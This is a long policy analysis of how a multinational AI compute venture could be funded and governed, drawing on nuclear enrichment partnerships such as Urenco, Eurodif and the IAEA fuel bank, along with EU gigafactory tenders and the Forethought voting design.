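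To project the cost of the leading cluster, Abecassis and colleagues started from the roughly $3 billion of hardware that xAI used for its Grok 3 model in 2025. They multiplied this by 1.9 each year, the average growth since 2019. For the cost of a leading training run, they started from Grok 4's $480 million, which covers hardware and electricity but not staff, and multiplied it by 2.4 each year.

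| Year | Leading cluster | Leading training run |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2026 | $5.7 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2027 | $10.8 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 2028 | $20.6 billion | $6.6 billion |

These are costs for one cluster or one run, and a leading company may pay for several in a year. Other forecasts are much higher. Abecassis and colleagues cite Belfield's estimate of $10 billion to $100 billion for a leading cluster in 2028, and an estimate of hundreds of billions by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. They also note that the head of Anthropic expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times their own figure.

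Company budgets for 2026 also suggest that the projection is low. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). A $5.7 billion cluster would take less than 3 per cent of Amazon's budget. These budgets also cover many smaller data centres and other purchases, but the companies could afford a larger cluster than the projected one. The joint venture costs in the next table are therefore best read as minimums.

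| Joint cluster compared with the largest private one | Cost in 2026 | Cost in 2028 | Relative size after two years without new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | $0.6 billion | $2.1 billion | 3% |
| One-third | $1.9 billion | $6.9 billion | 9% |
| Equal | $5.7 billion | $20.6 billion | 28% |

The last column divides the starting share by 1.9 twice, because the cost of the largest private cluster grows by that factor each year. At this rate, a joint cluster that began level with the leader would fall to a third of the leader's size in about 20 months and to a tenth, roughly Eurochemic's size relative to La Hague, in just over three and a half years. Its share of computing power would fall faster, because newer chips do more computing for the same money.

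Construction time makes this worse. If members order a cluster the size of today's largest and it takes 18 months to build, it will open at about 38 per cent of the size of the largest cluster at that time. To match that cluster, they would have to order one 2.6 times as large as today's largest.

Staying level with the frontier would mean paying for a new leading cluster every year, at a total of $37 billion from 2026 to 2028. Keeping to a third of that level would cost about $12 billion, and keeping to a tenth about $4 billion, before staff and electricity. Ten members splitting the $37 billion would each pay less than $4 billion over the three years. But on Belfield's upper estimate, a single cluster to match the leader in 2028 would cost each member $10 billion.

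### Europe's seven gigafactories

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the European Union and participating countries, is the nearest working example of shared public compute. It has set up 12 supercomputers, whose users apply for machine time, and oversees 19 smaller centres called AI factories. In July 2026 it invited bids from companies to build up to seven much larger sites, called AI gigafactories. The plan is to combine €10 billion of public money with €20 billion of private investment, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026).

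At the exchange rate in that report, the full €30 billion is about $34 billion. At their 2026 rates, Amazon will spend that much in 57 days and Meta in 86. Europe would spread the money over several years, and much of it is not yet firmly committed. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the firm EU contribution at around €1 billion, which member states should match. Most of the remaining public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

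The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out two sizes of site:

| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size in the first phase | 25,000 H100 equivalents each | 40,000 each |
| Minimum size when complete | 75,000 each | 100,000 each |
| EU money in the first phase | €100 million each | €200 million each |
| Maximum EU money in total | €500 million each | €1 billion each |

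The completed sites would have at least 600,000 H100 equivalents between them. That is more than seven times the October 2025 count for the six bridge powers in the earlier table, and more than half the American count.

Each site would still be much smaller than the private leader. The EU will pay no more than 17 per cent of what a site spends on computing equipment, so a large site must spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion. That is $6.7 billion, or about a third of the projected cost of the leading cluster in 2028. In the first phase, a large site needs to spend only €1.2 billion, or about $1.3 billion, to receive the full €200 million. If it opened in 2028 with only that equipment, it would be about 7 per cent of the leader's size. Companies may build more, but they receive no additional EU money for doing so.

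Timing could widen the gap. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2026) expected to select the winners in early 2027 and to have the sites running within 18 months. In November it moved the bid deadline for the medium sites to February 2027 so that governments could finish their national budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Over that delay of less than three months, the projected cost of the leading cluster grows by about 16 per cent.

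If the whole €30 billion went to a single cluster, it would buy one more than one and a half times as expensive as the projected leader of 2028. But EuroHPC expects the gigafactories to be in at least seven countries, and a host government commits money only to the site on its own territory. Europe's nuclear research had a similar problem. Under the principle of "fair return", each member of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, claimed benefits in return for its contribution. CVCE's *Die Gründe für das Scheitern*, a history of Euratom's failures, recounts that the community's research centre ended up divided between Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany.

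Developers can train one model across several sites, and EuroHPC allows bids that link sites in different countries. Abecassis and colleagues also favour spreading some of the compute, but they expect concentrated clusters to keep a performance advantage. Seven sites are better suited to serving many businesses and researchers than to training one frontier model.

### Who pays, who owns and who gets the machine time

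Each gigafactory will belong to a group of companies, public bodies and investors, not to EuroHPC, and the group must pay to build and run it. The specifications estimate the cost at €4 billion to €5 billion or more per site. A lead organisation controlled by EU states or citizens must have a central role in running the site.

The EU and its member states support the project by agreeing to buy machine time in advance, at a fixed price and typically over five years. This gives the companies a reliable customer and helps them raise private money, but they bear most of the loss if demand is weak. The host government must at least match the EU's contribution, alone or with other governments. For instance, two states could provide €120 million and €80 million to match €200 million from the EU.

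Eighteen member states signed the agreement to buy machine time together, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. A signatory that does not host a site can buy time at a site in another country. Governments that commit no money do not take part in the joint purchase, according to an earlier EuroHPC Joint Undertaking guide. If a winning project has full-size sites in several countries, the EU divides its money equally between them. If one site is smaller, the EU divides the money in proportion to the number of chips at each site. A site with 40,000 chips would receive four-fifths and its partner with 10,000 would receive one-fifth.

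This arrangement solves one of Eurochemic's problems, because a government that needs little machine time does not have to pay for a whole plant. It is less suitable for a joint frontier laboratory. If the EU and the host each pay 17 per cent of the equipment cost, and machine time is allocated in proportion to payment, together they get the equivalent of 34,000 chips on a site with 100,000. They would probably get fewer, since their payments also cover services and running costs.

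A frontier training run needs most of a large cluster for weeks or months. Under the specifications, operators would give the public buyers a single block of capacity for exceptionally heavy work only on a "best-efforts basis". A commercial customer with a long contract could be using the chips when the governments want to begin training. Founders of a joint laboratory would need a firm right to the whole cluster at agreed times, and would have to pay the operator for the business it lost.

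Running costs are another disadvantage for Europe. McNeil cites a European Commission report that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. Members with cheaper electricity, such as Canada, could host some of the machines.

### How far efficient methods can close the gap

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership could compete on a smaller budget. They cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which used better designs and a narrower focus to get results comparable to, though below, those of the leading models. They suggest that the partnership run many small experiments and only a few large training projects.

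Growth rates give a rough test of this argument. Fivefold yearly growth in training compute, combined with Ho's central estimate of a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, improves the frontier as much as a fiftyfold increase in compute would. Suppose a venture always has a share *f* of the leader's training compute and learns every new method at once. It is then behind by

**ln(1/f) ÷ ln(50) years**

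With a tenth of the leader's compute, the venture is about seven months behind. The next table gives the result for the middle and both ends of Ho's range.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay with one-tenth of the compute | Delay with one-third |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 12 months | 6 months |
| Tenfold | 7 months | 3 months |
| Fiftyfold | 5 months | 2 months |

So a venture with a tenth of the compute could in principle have models less than a year behind the frontier. That would suit members who mainly want a reliable supply for business and government. It would be less useful if a few months' lead had great military value.

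The calculation is optimistic about the venture in two ways. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, and if these took six months to reach the venture, its delay with a tenth of the compute would grow from seven months to almost eleven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also found that some efficiency gains are larger in bigger training runs, so a small cluster may benefit less from them. Distillation from the leader's models could make up some of the difference, but the venture cannot count on it, since it exists because its members fear being cut off from those models.

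The venture must also keep buying chips to hold its share. If it stopped, its delay would grow by about five months every year at Ho's central rate, even if it kept learning every new method.

The evidence from companies in 2026 is mixed. By July, Mistral ran one of the largest AI data centres in the EU, but McNeil reports that it had not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek. DeepSeek's progress suggests that a company outside the United States can stay competitive, though Mistral's suggests that talent and efficient design may not be enough. Cursor moved from adapting a shared base model to training its own, which also suggests that companies with efficient methods still want more compute. The leading laboratories can also combine efficient methods with more compute.

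Founders could therefore choose an acceptable delay and set contributions to match. If the projected growth continued after 2028, a cluster a tenth the size of the leader's would cost $3.9 billion in 2029 and $7.4 billion in 2030. Members would have to agree at the start to payments that nearly doubled each year, or accept that the joint models would fall further behind. They could review the target whenever the leader's spending changed, but a member that expected to leave would have little reason to approve the next increase.

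## Dividing votes between governments and managers

Members of a joint venture must decide whom to supply, what to build next and what each of them may do with the technology at home. Giving every member a veto may leave the venture unable to act, while letting one member decide alone leaves the others with little more than an investment. Since the 1970s Urenco has divided these decisions between a company and a committee of governments. A British request in 2026 raised a question that the committee has no clear power to decide.

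### One company and three governments

Ministers from Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970, and it took effect in July 1971. Urenco's board sets the company's strategy and answers to the shareholders, while its managers run the plants. A Joint Committee of officials from the three governments oversees the company. It deals with inspections, secrecy rules, exports of enriched uranium and centrifuge technology, and changes in the company's ownership. According to Urenco's *Governance*, the committee has no role in daily operations.

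Each government has an equal vote in the committee, regardless of how much of the company or of any plant its country owns, and all three must agree for a decision to pass. Scheinman adds that the committee decides on new members and on the non-proliferation conditions attached to sales.

The treaty also lets any government leave after the first ten years, with a year's notice. Dirk Bannink of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear documentation centre, wrote a critical history of Urenco for the treaty's fiftieth anniversary. According to this history, most observers expected one departure to end the whole treaty, so a government could use the threat of leaving to force a decision.

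### The dispute over fuel for Brazil

In June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with a complete nuclear industry, including power stations, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. Urenco would enrich uranium for the reactors. Brazil was a military dictatorship outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it openly wanted nuclear explosives, supposedly for peaceful purposes. Inspectors would have monitored the fuel, but the agreement did not restrict how Brazil could separate and store the plutonium that formed in it.

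The Dutch government found this insufficient. According to Scheinman, Dutch objections forced West Germany to negotiate a revised agreement, under which any plutonium from Urenco's fuel would go into an acceptable international storage system. Scheinman credits this result to the two levels of control, which let the governments argue about the sale without disrupting the plants.

Bannink describes a much harder fight. The Dutch agreed to the supply in the Joint Committee in March 1976, but the smallest party in their coalition threatened a cabinet crisis over the safeguards. Britain and West Germany did not want to reopen the terms, and both threatened to let the treaty lapse in 1981. West Germany also warned that it would have to build an enrichment plant at home if the Dutch did not soon expand the one at Almelo. A new Dutch government agreed to the expansion at the end of 1977. In March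 1978 at least 45,000 people demonstrated in Almelo, and in June the Dutch parliament approved the supply.

The two accounts differ mainly over who gave up more. Both are consistent with a small partner using its veto to win a condition from a larger one, then coming under heavy pressure to let the sale proceed. The condition may have had little practical effect, because talks on an international storage system for plutonium ended in 1982 without agreement and West Germany never delivered the reprocessing plant.

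Secrecy made it hard for the Dutch parliament to judge what its government had obtained. According to Bannink, parliament approved the expansion at Almelo assuming that this would prevent a plant from being built in Germany. But the Joint Committee had made secret agreements in 1974 and 1977 that reportedly allowed a German plant once Urenco's total capacity reached a certain level. The German plant at Gronau opened in 1985.

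The committee's papers are still secret. When the Laka Foundation tried to obtain some of them, an Amsterdam court ruled that the treaty's secrecy rules took precedence over Dutch law. An AI venture with a similar committee could at least publish how each government voted, even if it had to keep technical details secret.

### Ownership changed but the veto remained

While the governments argued about Brazil, Urenco's plants were becoming more national. The host country's share of each plant rose from a third to two-thirds and then to 90 per cent. If the other two countries split the rest equally, each one's share fell from a third to a sixth and then to a twentieth. Scheinman reports that management also became much less multinational, so the partners probably had fewer people inside one another's plants.

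The votes in the Joint Committee stayed equal, so a government whose country owned a twentieth of a plant could still veto an export from it. According to Bannink, Urenco took ownership of all the plants in 1993, which again gave each country an equal share in every one. Founders of an AI venture could likewise let members invest different amounts without giving the largest investor more votes on political questions.

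But a veto restrains the venture only if a government uses it. According to an American government audit that Bannink cites, the Joint Committee agreed that Urenco could supply fuel to the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American power company. The committee knew that some of the company's reactors could produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that nuclear warheads need. Urenco argued that the fuel was mainly for electricity and that the tritium was a by-product, but the American government classed tritium production as military. Because all three governments were in favour, the unanimity rule did not prevent a looser reading of peaceful use.

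### Britain's request for military fuel

Urenco announced Britain's request on 29 June 2026, but the British government had announced its plan for a military fuel cycle in November 2024. Britain stopped making highly enriched uranium in 1962 and has depended on the United States for it since. The United States stopped making it in 1992. The International Panel on Fissile Materials thinks Britain is worried about future American supplies.

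Two treaties govern what Urenco may do. The Treaty of Almelo covers the original partnership. The Treaty of Cardiff, signed in 2005, brought in France so that the company now called Orano could become a joint owner of Urenco's centrifuge manufacturer, the Enrichment Technology Company. The table follows the panel's reading of both treaties.

| What Britain might want to do | What the treaties provide |
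|---|---|
| Make weapon-grade uranium for bombs in a Urenco plant | Almelo forbids it |
| Make submarine fuel in Urenco's plant at Capenhurst in England | Almelo does not forbid it. The plant must stay open to inspection, but Britain could legally withdraw the military material from safeguards |
| Build a separate military plant with Urenco's centrifuges | Neither treaty forbids it, but Cardiff's guarantee of centrifuge supplies does not apply |

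The gaps come from how the negotiators defined the bans. The ban on weapon-grade uranium covers only uranium for explosives. The ban on using centrifuges outside the partnership covers only commercial use, and a plant that supplies only the navy is not commercial. Almelo's other limits on military use apply only to states without nuclear weapons, which excludes Britain.

The panel expects Britain to choose a separate plant. Urenco's other owners would probably not allow military production at Capenhurst, because the company exists to enrich uranium commercially.

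Britain did something similar in 1984, when a military enrichment unit opened at Capenhurst under a contract with the Royal Navy. Bannink reports that the unit never made highly enriched uranium. It enriched uranium to more than 5 per cent and sent it to the United States, either for further enrichment or in exchange for highly enriched uranium. The British defence ministry cancelled the contract in 1991. Bannink also quotes a Dutch member of parliament who said in 1982 that each country owned the centrifuge technique and could use it for its own military purposes, so at least some Dutch politicians understood the British position long before 2026.

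The Dutch foreign minister answered the request in a letter to parliament on the day of the announcement. According to the letter, Britain had reserved the option, when Urenco was founded, of using the company's technology for national defence, and Urenco was obliged to cooperate. The Dutch cabinet thought the British plan would contribute to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. An accompanying memo called the request compatible with Almelo and the Non-Proliferation Treaty but withheld further details. The government gave no sign that it would ask parliament for approval.

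Drimble's *Urenco to Enrich Uranium for British Military Program* (2026) described this as a break with an earlier Dutch principle and a step towards using Urenco's uranium in nuclear weapons. Britain has asked only for help with reactor fuel, and the Treaty of Almelo still bars the joint plants from making material for bombs. But neither treaty would stop a separate British plant from doing so. Britain has voluntarily stopped producing uranium for weapons, and the panel notes that to convince other countries of this, Britain would have to prove that none of the new material went into warheads.

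The treaties alone do not easily explain the Dutch claim that Urenco must cooperate. The panel reads them as neither forbidding nor guaranteeing the supply of centrifuges to a British military plant. The obligation may come from an understanding reached when Urenco was founded, but it is unclear whether anyone recorded one.

### How the partners could still refuse

Neither the Joint Committee nor the four-country committee set up under the Treaty of Cardiff has an explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a member or attach conditions to their supply. The governments do have such a power over outsiders. The United States had to accept the Treaty of Almelo's conditions in a separate treaty before Urenco could build a plant there. So the partners had more control over an outsider's use of the technology than over Britain's.

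According to the panel, the Dutch, German or French side could still refuse through the Enrichment Technology Company by instructing its representatives to vote against supplying the centrifuges. Legally this would be an internal company decision, so the public might never learn how the representatives had voted. Almelo's two levels were supposed to keep political disputes out of the business, but the only clear opportunity to block a military project here is a vote within the company.

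France is very unlikely to object. Its own enrichment plant uses the same centrifuges and supplies uranium for French naval reactors.

The German government had made no public statement when the panel published its analysis. The panel suggested that the government might still be deciding or might want to avoid a public debate. It also noted that the government faced less pressure to comment because two utilities hold the German shares.

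That will change if the German government buys the utilities' stake. The €4 billion reportedly meant for the purchase appeared in negotiations over Germany's 2027 budget on 12 November 2026. BÖRSE ONLINE carried reports that the utilities wanted to sell because Germany had given up nuclear power and because Urenco was doing more military work at Britain's request. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) reports that the government and both utilities declined to comment.

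Britain may have encouraged the purchase. *Tysklands energiplan* (Stenlund 2026) relays a report by the newspaper Handelsblatt that the British government asked the German government to keep Urenco under European control after American buyers showed interest in a stake. As a shareholder, the German government would have a more direct say over the company and its centrifuge business, in addition to its vote in the Joint Committee. It could use that influence against the British project, but the reported request suggests that Britain did not expect it to.

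### Counting votes in a joint AI project

MacAskill's design for Forethought ties votes to investment. The United States would own 52 per cent, the eight other founders would own 15 per cent between them, and 10 per cent would be reserved for countries in good standing. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but the companies' shares would carry no votes.

Most decisions would need more than half of the votes. For major ones, such as releasing model weights, the main proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The attached draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes for these decisions.

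The American share of the vote depends on who buys the last 23 per cent of the shares, because shares without votes are not counted in the voting total. The next table assumes that countries in good standing can vote and that unsold shares have no votes.

| Who owns the last 23 per cent | Voting shares, as a percentage of all shares | American share of the vote | Further shares the US needs for two-thirds |
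|---|---|---|---|
| Countries own all of it | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| Countries and companies own half each | 88.5 | 59% | 7.0 |
| Companies own all of it, or nobody has bought any yet | 77 | 68% | None |

In the last row, the United States alone has more than two-thirds of the votes (52 ÷ 77, or 67.5 per cent). It would keep this position until other countries had bought more than one of the 23 percentage points. Until then, the draft treaty would let it choose the AI developer, release the weights, judge whether other countries were in good standing and amend the treaty without any other country's support. If countries in good standing had no votes either, the American share would be 78 per cent.

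The founders' condition would prevent this. The next table assumes that all the shares carry votes and nobody abstains.

| Decision | Who can pass it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Major, under the draft treaty | The United States and any countries with another 14.7 per cent | The United States, or other countries with more than a third of the votes |
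| Major, under the main proposal | The United States and five other founders, if together with other supporters they have two-thirds of the votes | The United States, any four founders, or other countries with more than a third of the votes |
| Unlocking encrypted model weights | Any six founders | Any four founders |

The eight smaller founders have little power without the founders' condition. Together they have 15 per cent, too little to block a major decision if the United States finds enough support elsewhere. The condition lets any four block such a decision, however small their investments.

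The last row of the table concerns a technical safeguard. If it proves feasible, MacAskill would encrypt the weights and divide the means of unlocking them among the nine founders, so that six would have to cooperate, regardless of how much each had invested. The United States and the four founders that already share intelligence with it would be one founder short. The four founders chosen for their role in chip production could together stop the other five from unlocking the weights.

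Any six of the eight smaller founders could also unlock the weights without the United States. The four chip-producing founders would need only two others, such as Britain and Canada. The treaty would not permit this, because releasing the weights is a major decision that requires American votes. But the six would have the technical means, and half of the project's computing power would be in founder countries other than the United States. MacAskill's safeguard against an American takeover would therefore let six allies take the model themselves. Requiring an American part of the key would remove this danger, but would let the United States keep the weights locked.

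New Zealand, the smallest founder, could also end up without a seat on the project's board, even though it would hold part of the key to the weights. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat. If the eight founders divided their 15 per cent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand's share would be well below that threshold.

MacAskill calls the proposal work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. These are mostly drafting faults, and the founders could correct several by keeping the founders' condition and holding the American share of the vote at 52 per cent, regardless of who bought the other shares.

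### Speed and restraint

A simple model for comparing the voting rules assumes that each country decides independently, with a 90 per cent chance of supporting a widely popular proposal and a 50 per cent chance of supporting a controversial one. The table gives the chance that each proposal passes.

| Rule | Popular proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One country has more than half of the votes | 90% | 50% |
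| Any six of nine countries | 99% | 25% |
| The United States and at least five of eight others | 90% | 18% |
| All three countries, as at Urenco | 73% | 13% |
| All nine countries | 39% | 0.2% |

Unanimity can work for three countries but would often block decisions among nine. Adding the founders' condition to the American majority looks much better, because it barely affects popular proposals and stops most of the controversial ones that the United States could otherwise pass alone. But governments do not decide independently. The Dutch came under pressure from both partners over Brazil, and allies that depend on the United States for their defence might rarely vote against it. The founders' condition would then restrain the United States less than it does in the table.

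How long a decision takes can be as important as whether it passes. The Dutch parliament approved the supply to Brazil three years after West Germany signed its agreement. If an AI venture started with a cluster as large as the largest private one and took three years to agree on new chips, its cluster would by then be about a seventh the size of the largest private one, assuming the growth rate that Abecassis and colleagues use.

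Two-level boards are meant to limit such delays. Scheinman notes that Intelsat also separated political questions from ordinary management, and thinks this reduces but does not remove the risk of political disputes disrupting the business. In an AI venture, managers could buy chips within an agreed budget, schedule routine work and repair security faults without asking governments. The governments would vote on admitting new members, releasing the model weights and doing work for armed forces.

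Some decisions would be hard to assign. Starting a large training run is an operational decision in an ordinary company, but it could also create a dangerous new capability. Enrichment plants have fewer decisions of this kind, because their managers can operate for years below an agreed enrichment level. An AI venture could similarly require the governments' approval for training runs above an agreed amount of computing power, but it would have to lower that limit as algorithms improved.

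The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when members disagree. Urenco could not export to Brazil without the committee's approval, so the Dutch veto held up the sale. Britain does not need the committee's permission to build a military plant, so a Dutch or German vote against one would not stop it. For AI, founders could require broad agreement to start a dangerous activity but let a small number of members halt it. MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres. If each leader could use them alone, any founding country could stop the work, but it could also threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute.

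### Agreeing on military use at the start

Britain's request shows why founders need to settle what members may do outside the venture as well as inside it. Almelo's negotiators named particular forbidden uses, but their list did not clearly cover fuel for a military reactor. AI has many more uses that such a list could leave unclear. An armed force could use the same model to plan deliveries, repair its software, analyse intelligence or choose targets. A treaty that banned only "AI weapons" would leave governments arguing about most of these.

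Founders could instead list the permitted uses and require a vote on everything else. This would be slower, but a member could not start a new military programme just because the negotiators had not foreseen it.

Forethought's draft treaty leaves some room for such a programme. Members need the project's approval to train a model elsewhere if it exceeds the project's limit, but the draft does not list this approval as a major decision. If the draft is read literally, the United States could use its 52 per cent of the votes to approve its own training run. A model built for intelligence analysis or targeting might also pass the project's check, which tests only whether the model could automate AI research.

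To avoid a dispute like the one over Urenco, the founding agreement would have to settle at least these questions:

- whether members' armed forces and intelligence services may use the joint models, and for what
- whether members may use the venture's training methods, software or staff in national programmes
- whether the venture must help with such a programme, may refuse or must refuse
- who decides in doubtful cases, and whether the work may begin before they have decided

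The United States might refuse to join if the terms limited its armed forces too much. According to the Dutch government, Britain kept its military option from the beginning, and a stricter treaty might have kept it out of Urenco. But France, which also has nuclear weapons, agreed under the Treaty of Cardiff that plants on its territory using the shared technology would not make weapon-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. The treaty places no such limit on Britain.

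Even a generous military exemption would be better in writing. The other members could then decide whether to join on those terms, ask for something in return or withhold their most sensitive methods. They have the most influence before they contribute money and technology. By 2026 Britain had shared in Urenco's centrifuge work for more than half a century, and its partners could no longer require a promise about how it would use the technology before giving it access.

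## Guaranteeing partners their share of the output

Members that cannot make the product themselves usually care most about receiving their share, even in a dispute with the host, because a vote is little use if the fuel never arrives. In the 1970s, Eurodif, the French-led enrichment company, promised its members their share. The IAEA group called the venture a success, while Iran cites it as a reason to enrich its own uranium.

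### One plant in France

Eurodif's owners shared a single plant at Tricastin in southern France. Each member invested in proportion to the share of the output it would take. The plant used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push uranium gas through porous barriers in more than a thousand stages. Only France held the barrier technology, so the other partners could own part of the plant without learning how to build another.

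French law alone governed Eurodif, whereas Urenco rests on a treaty, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. The IAEA group warned that a state can repeal or change its own law if no international agreement binds it. Still, the group wrote in 2005 that Eurodif had given its European partners "irrevocable security of supply" without sharing any sensitive technology.

Italy had more fuel than it needed. It had taken a 23 per cent share of the output when the company began. At the plant's full capacity of 10.8 million separative work units a year, that share was about 2.5 million units, enough for roughly 20 large reactors. Italy's nuclear programme grew far more slowly than planned and completed only one large reactor, but its contract still required Italy to take and pay for its share.

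Some Italian politicians wanted to leave Eurodif altogether. Scheinman reports that in the summer of 1980 the French partner, Cogema, agreed in principle to buy part of Italy's interest. Italy's share fell from 23 to 16 per cent, while Cogema's rose from 42 to 51 per cent, which gave it majority control. (Cogema gained two points more than Italy gave up, and Scheinman does not explain the difference.)

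A guaranteed share can therefore become a burden when a member's needs change, and selling it can give the host more power. An AI venture could avoid this by letting members sell a year's unused machine time without selling their votes. They would easily find buyers while chips are scarce. If demand fell, a member with a long commitment would be in Italy's position, and its chips would also soon be out of date.

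### What happened to Iran's share

According to Nephew and Clawson's *An "Enrichment Consortium" Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* (2025), Sweden sold its 10 per cent share of Eurodif to Iran in 1974. Iran held the share indirectly, through a 40 per cent stake in Sofidif, a joint company with France that owned 25 per cent of Eurodif. Iran also had 20 per cent of Coredif, a consortium set up to study and perhaps build a second plant, according to an American report quoted in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*.

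The shah's government lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion for the Tricastin plant in 1974. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10 per cent of the enriched uranium. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying, because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first. The plant started operating that year and never delivered any fuel to Iran.

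Iran demanded its loan back with interest. France replied that Iran owed money for the enrichment it had ordered and then cancelled. French companies tried to seize the loan repayments as compensation, which led to *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others*. The two governments eventually agreed that France would repay $330 million and that arbitrators would settle the rest. Iran's parliament ratified the agreement in May 1987, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987).

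The dispute may also have involved violence. In November 1986 gunmen killed Georges Besse, a former head of Eurodif. Nephew and Clawson write that the killers acknowledged acting at Iran's behest, and that France decided to repay a week later. Both claims are doubtful. French courts convicted members of Action directe, a far-left group, and by then Besse was running the car maker Renault, where he had cut thousands of jobs. MEES, an energy newsletter, refers to a report it published on the repayment agreement on 3 November, two weeks before the murder. If that report described the same agreement, the killing cannot have prompted it, although fear of further violence may have influenced later negotiations.

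The final settlement came at the end of 1991, when Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for its loan and interest. By then it wanted enriched uranium again and demanded delivery under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990.

Iran remained an indirect shareholder, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Iran could still earn dividends until France blocked them in 2007 under United Nations sanctions.

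Iranian officials say that Eurodif withheld Iran's uranium because of American pressure on France, and that Iran can never again rely entirely on foreign suppliers. They leave out Iran's own cancellation in 1979, but France did later refuse to supply fuel while Iran still owned part of the company. When the IAEA group praises Eurodif's security of supply, it mentions only the European partners. Elsewhere it compares Iran's problem with Italy's and notes that Iran got back most of its investment, but doesn't mention the years of litigation.

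Eurodif therefore kept its promise to partners that stayed on good terms with France. Assurance of supply is a stronger guarantee, because it must also hold during a political dispute. Iran's shares gave it no separate right to fuel once the contract had ended, and France controlled the plant, the money and the dividends.

### Two reserves that no country has needed

Ukraine's 10 per cent stake in Russia's Angarsk enrichment centre has also been worthless as a guarantee of supply since Russia invaded and Ukraine imposed sanctions on the centre.

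Countries don't need to own shares to use the two fuel reserves that the IAEA's board approved. Russia keeps one at Angarsk, and the IAEA's own reserve, known as the fuel bank, is in Kazakhstan. Nephew and Clawson trace the bank to a $50 million contribution in 2010 from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the investor Warren Buffett.

| | Russian reserve at Angarsk | IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan |
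|---|---|---|
| Size | 120 tonnes | About 90 tonnes |
| In place since | 2010 | 2019 |
| Who pays | Russia | Donors, who gave about $150 million |
| When a country can use it | Its supply has failed for political reasons, and it accepts inspection of all its nuclear activities | It cannot get fuel any other way, accepts full inspection and has no inspection dispute before the IAEA's board |
| Who decides | The IAEA's director general asks Russia to deliver | The IAEA's director general |
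| Known withdrawals | None | None |

Countries pay the market price for what they take. The IAEA's board approved the conditions in advance, so the director general can apply them without asking the board's 35 governments to vote again. This makes a quick decision more likely, though nobody has tested the arrangement in an emergency.

The 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in the IAEA's fuel bank would run one large reactor for about three years, but a country with ten such reactors would use it up in less than four months. The bank can help a small nuclear programme through a dispute, but it could not permanently replace a large programme's supplier. Because the bank is in landlocked Kazakhstan, the IAEA needed transit agreements with Russia and China.

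Neither reserve persuaded Iran to stop enriching uranium. One reason is that the Russian company Rosatom already supplies fuel for Iran's reactor at Bushehr, and Iranian officials describe enrichment at home as a necessary backup. To them, a reserve in Russia or Kazakhstan would be another foreign supply that other governments could block.

The bank's rules also exclude the countries that most need persuading. Iran could not have used the bank for much of the time since 2003 because it had inspection disputes before the IAEA's board. Relaxing the rules would mean supplying fuel to a country suspected of seeking a bomb.

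Nephew and Clawson think that Iran's leaders also hope to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, which reactor fuel cannot replace. And because the fuel reserves don't require a country to promise to stop enriching, it can keep its own plant and still qualify. In May 2025, American negotiators reportedly offered Iran a share in a regional enrichment consortium, again in exchange for limiting its own enrichment.

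### What a share of an AI venture would be

A share of an AI venture could take four forms. The table lists them roughly in order of increasing danger.

| Form of share | What the member receives | If the host cuts the member off | How the member could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Part of the profits | It loses the income | Spend the money on a national programme |
| Model access | Use of a model on the venture's machines | It loses the model immediately | Put the model to a forbidden use or distil it |
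| Machine time | Use of the chips for its own software | It keeps any models it has already trained and copied out | Train a forbidden model |
| Copy of the weights | The model itself | It keeps the model but gets no updates | Adapt the model to any task, pass it on or let thieves copy it |

The order is not fixed, since a member with a small, closely checked allowance of machine time may be less dangerous than one with unlimited access to a very capable model. If the venture had 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would perform about 10²⁶ operations in a month. A member with a tenth of the machine time would need ten months to do as many, and eight years to reach the 10²⁷ operations in MacAskill's proposed limit. Its quota would therefore limit its training, unless it could borrow other members' time or use better algorithms.

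More secure forms of supply are also more dangerous. A copy of the model weights best protects a member against being cut off, but the venture can never take it back. A power company can get similar protection with much less danger by storing several years' supply of reactor fuel in its own country.

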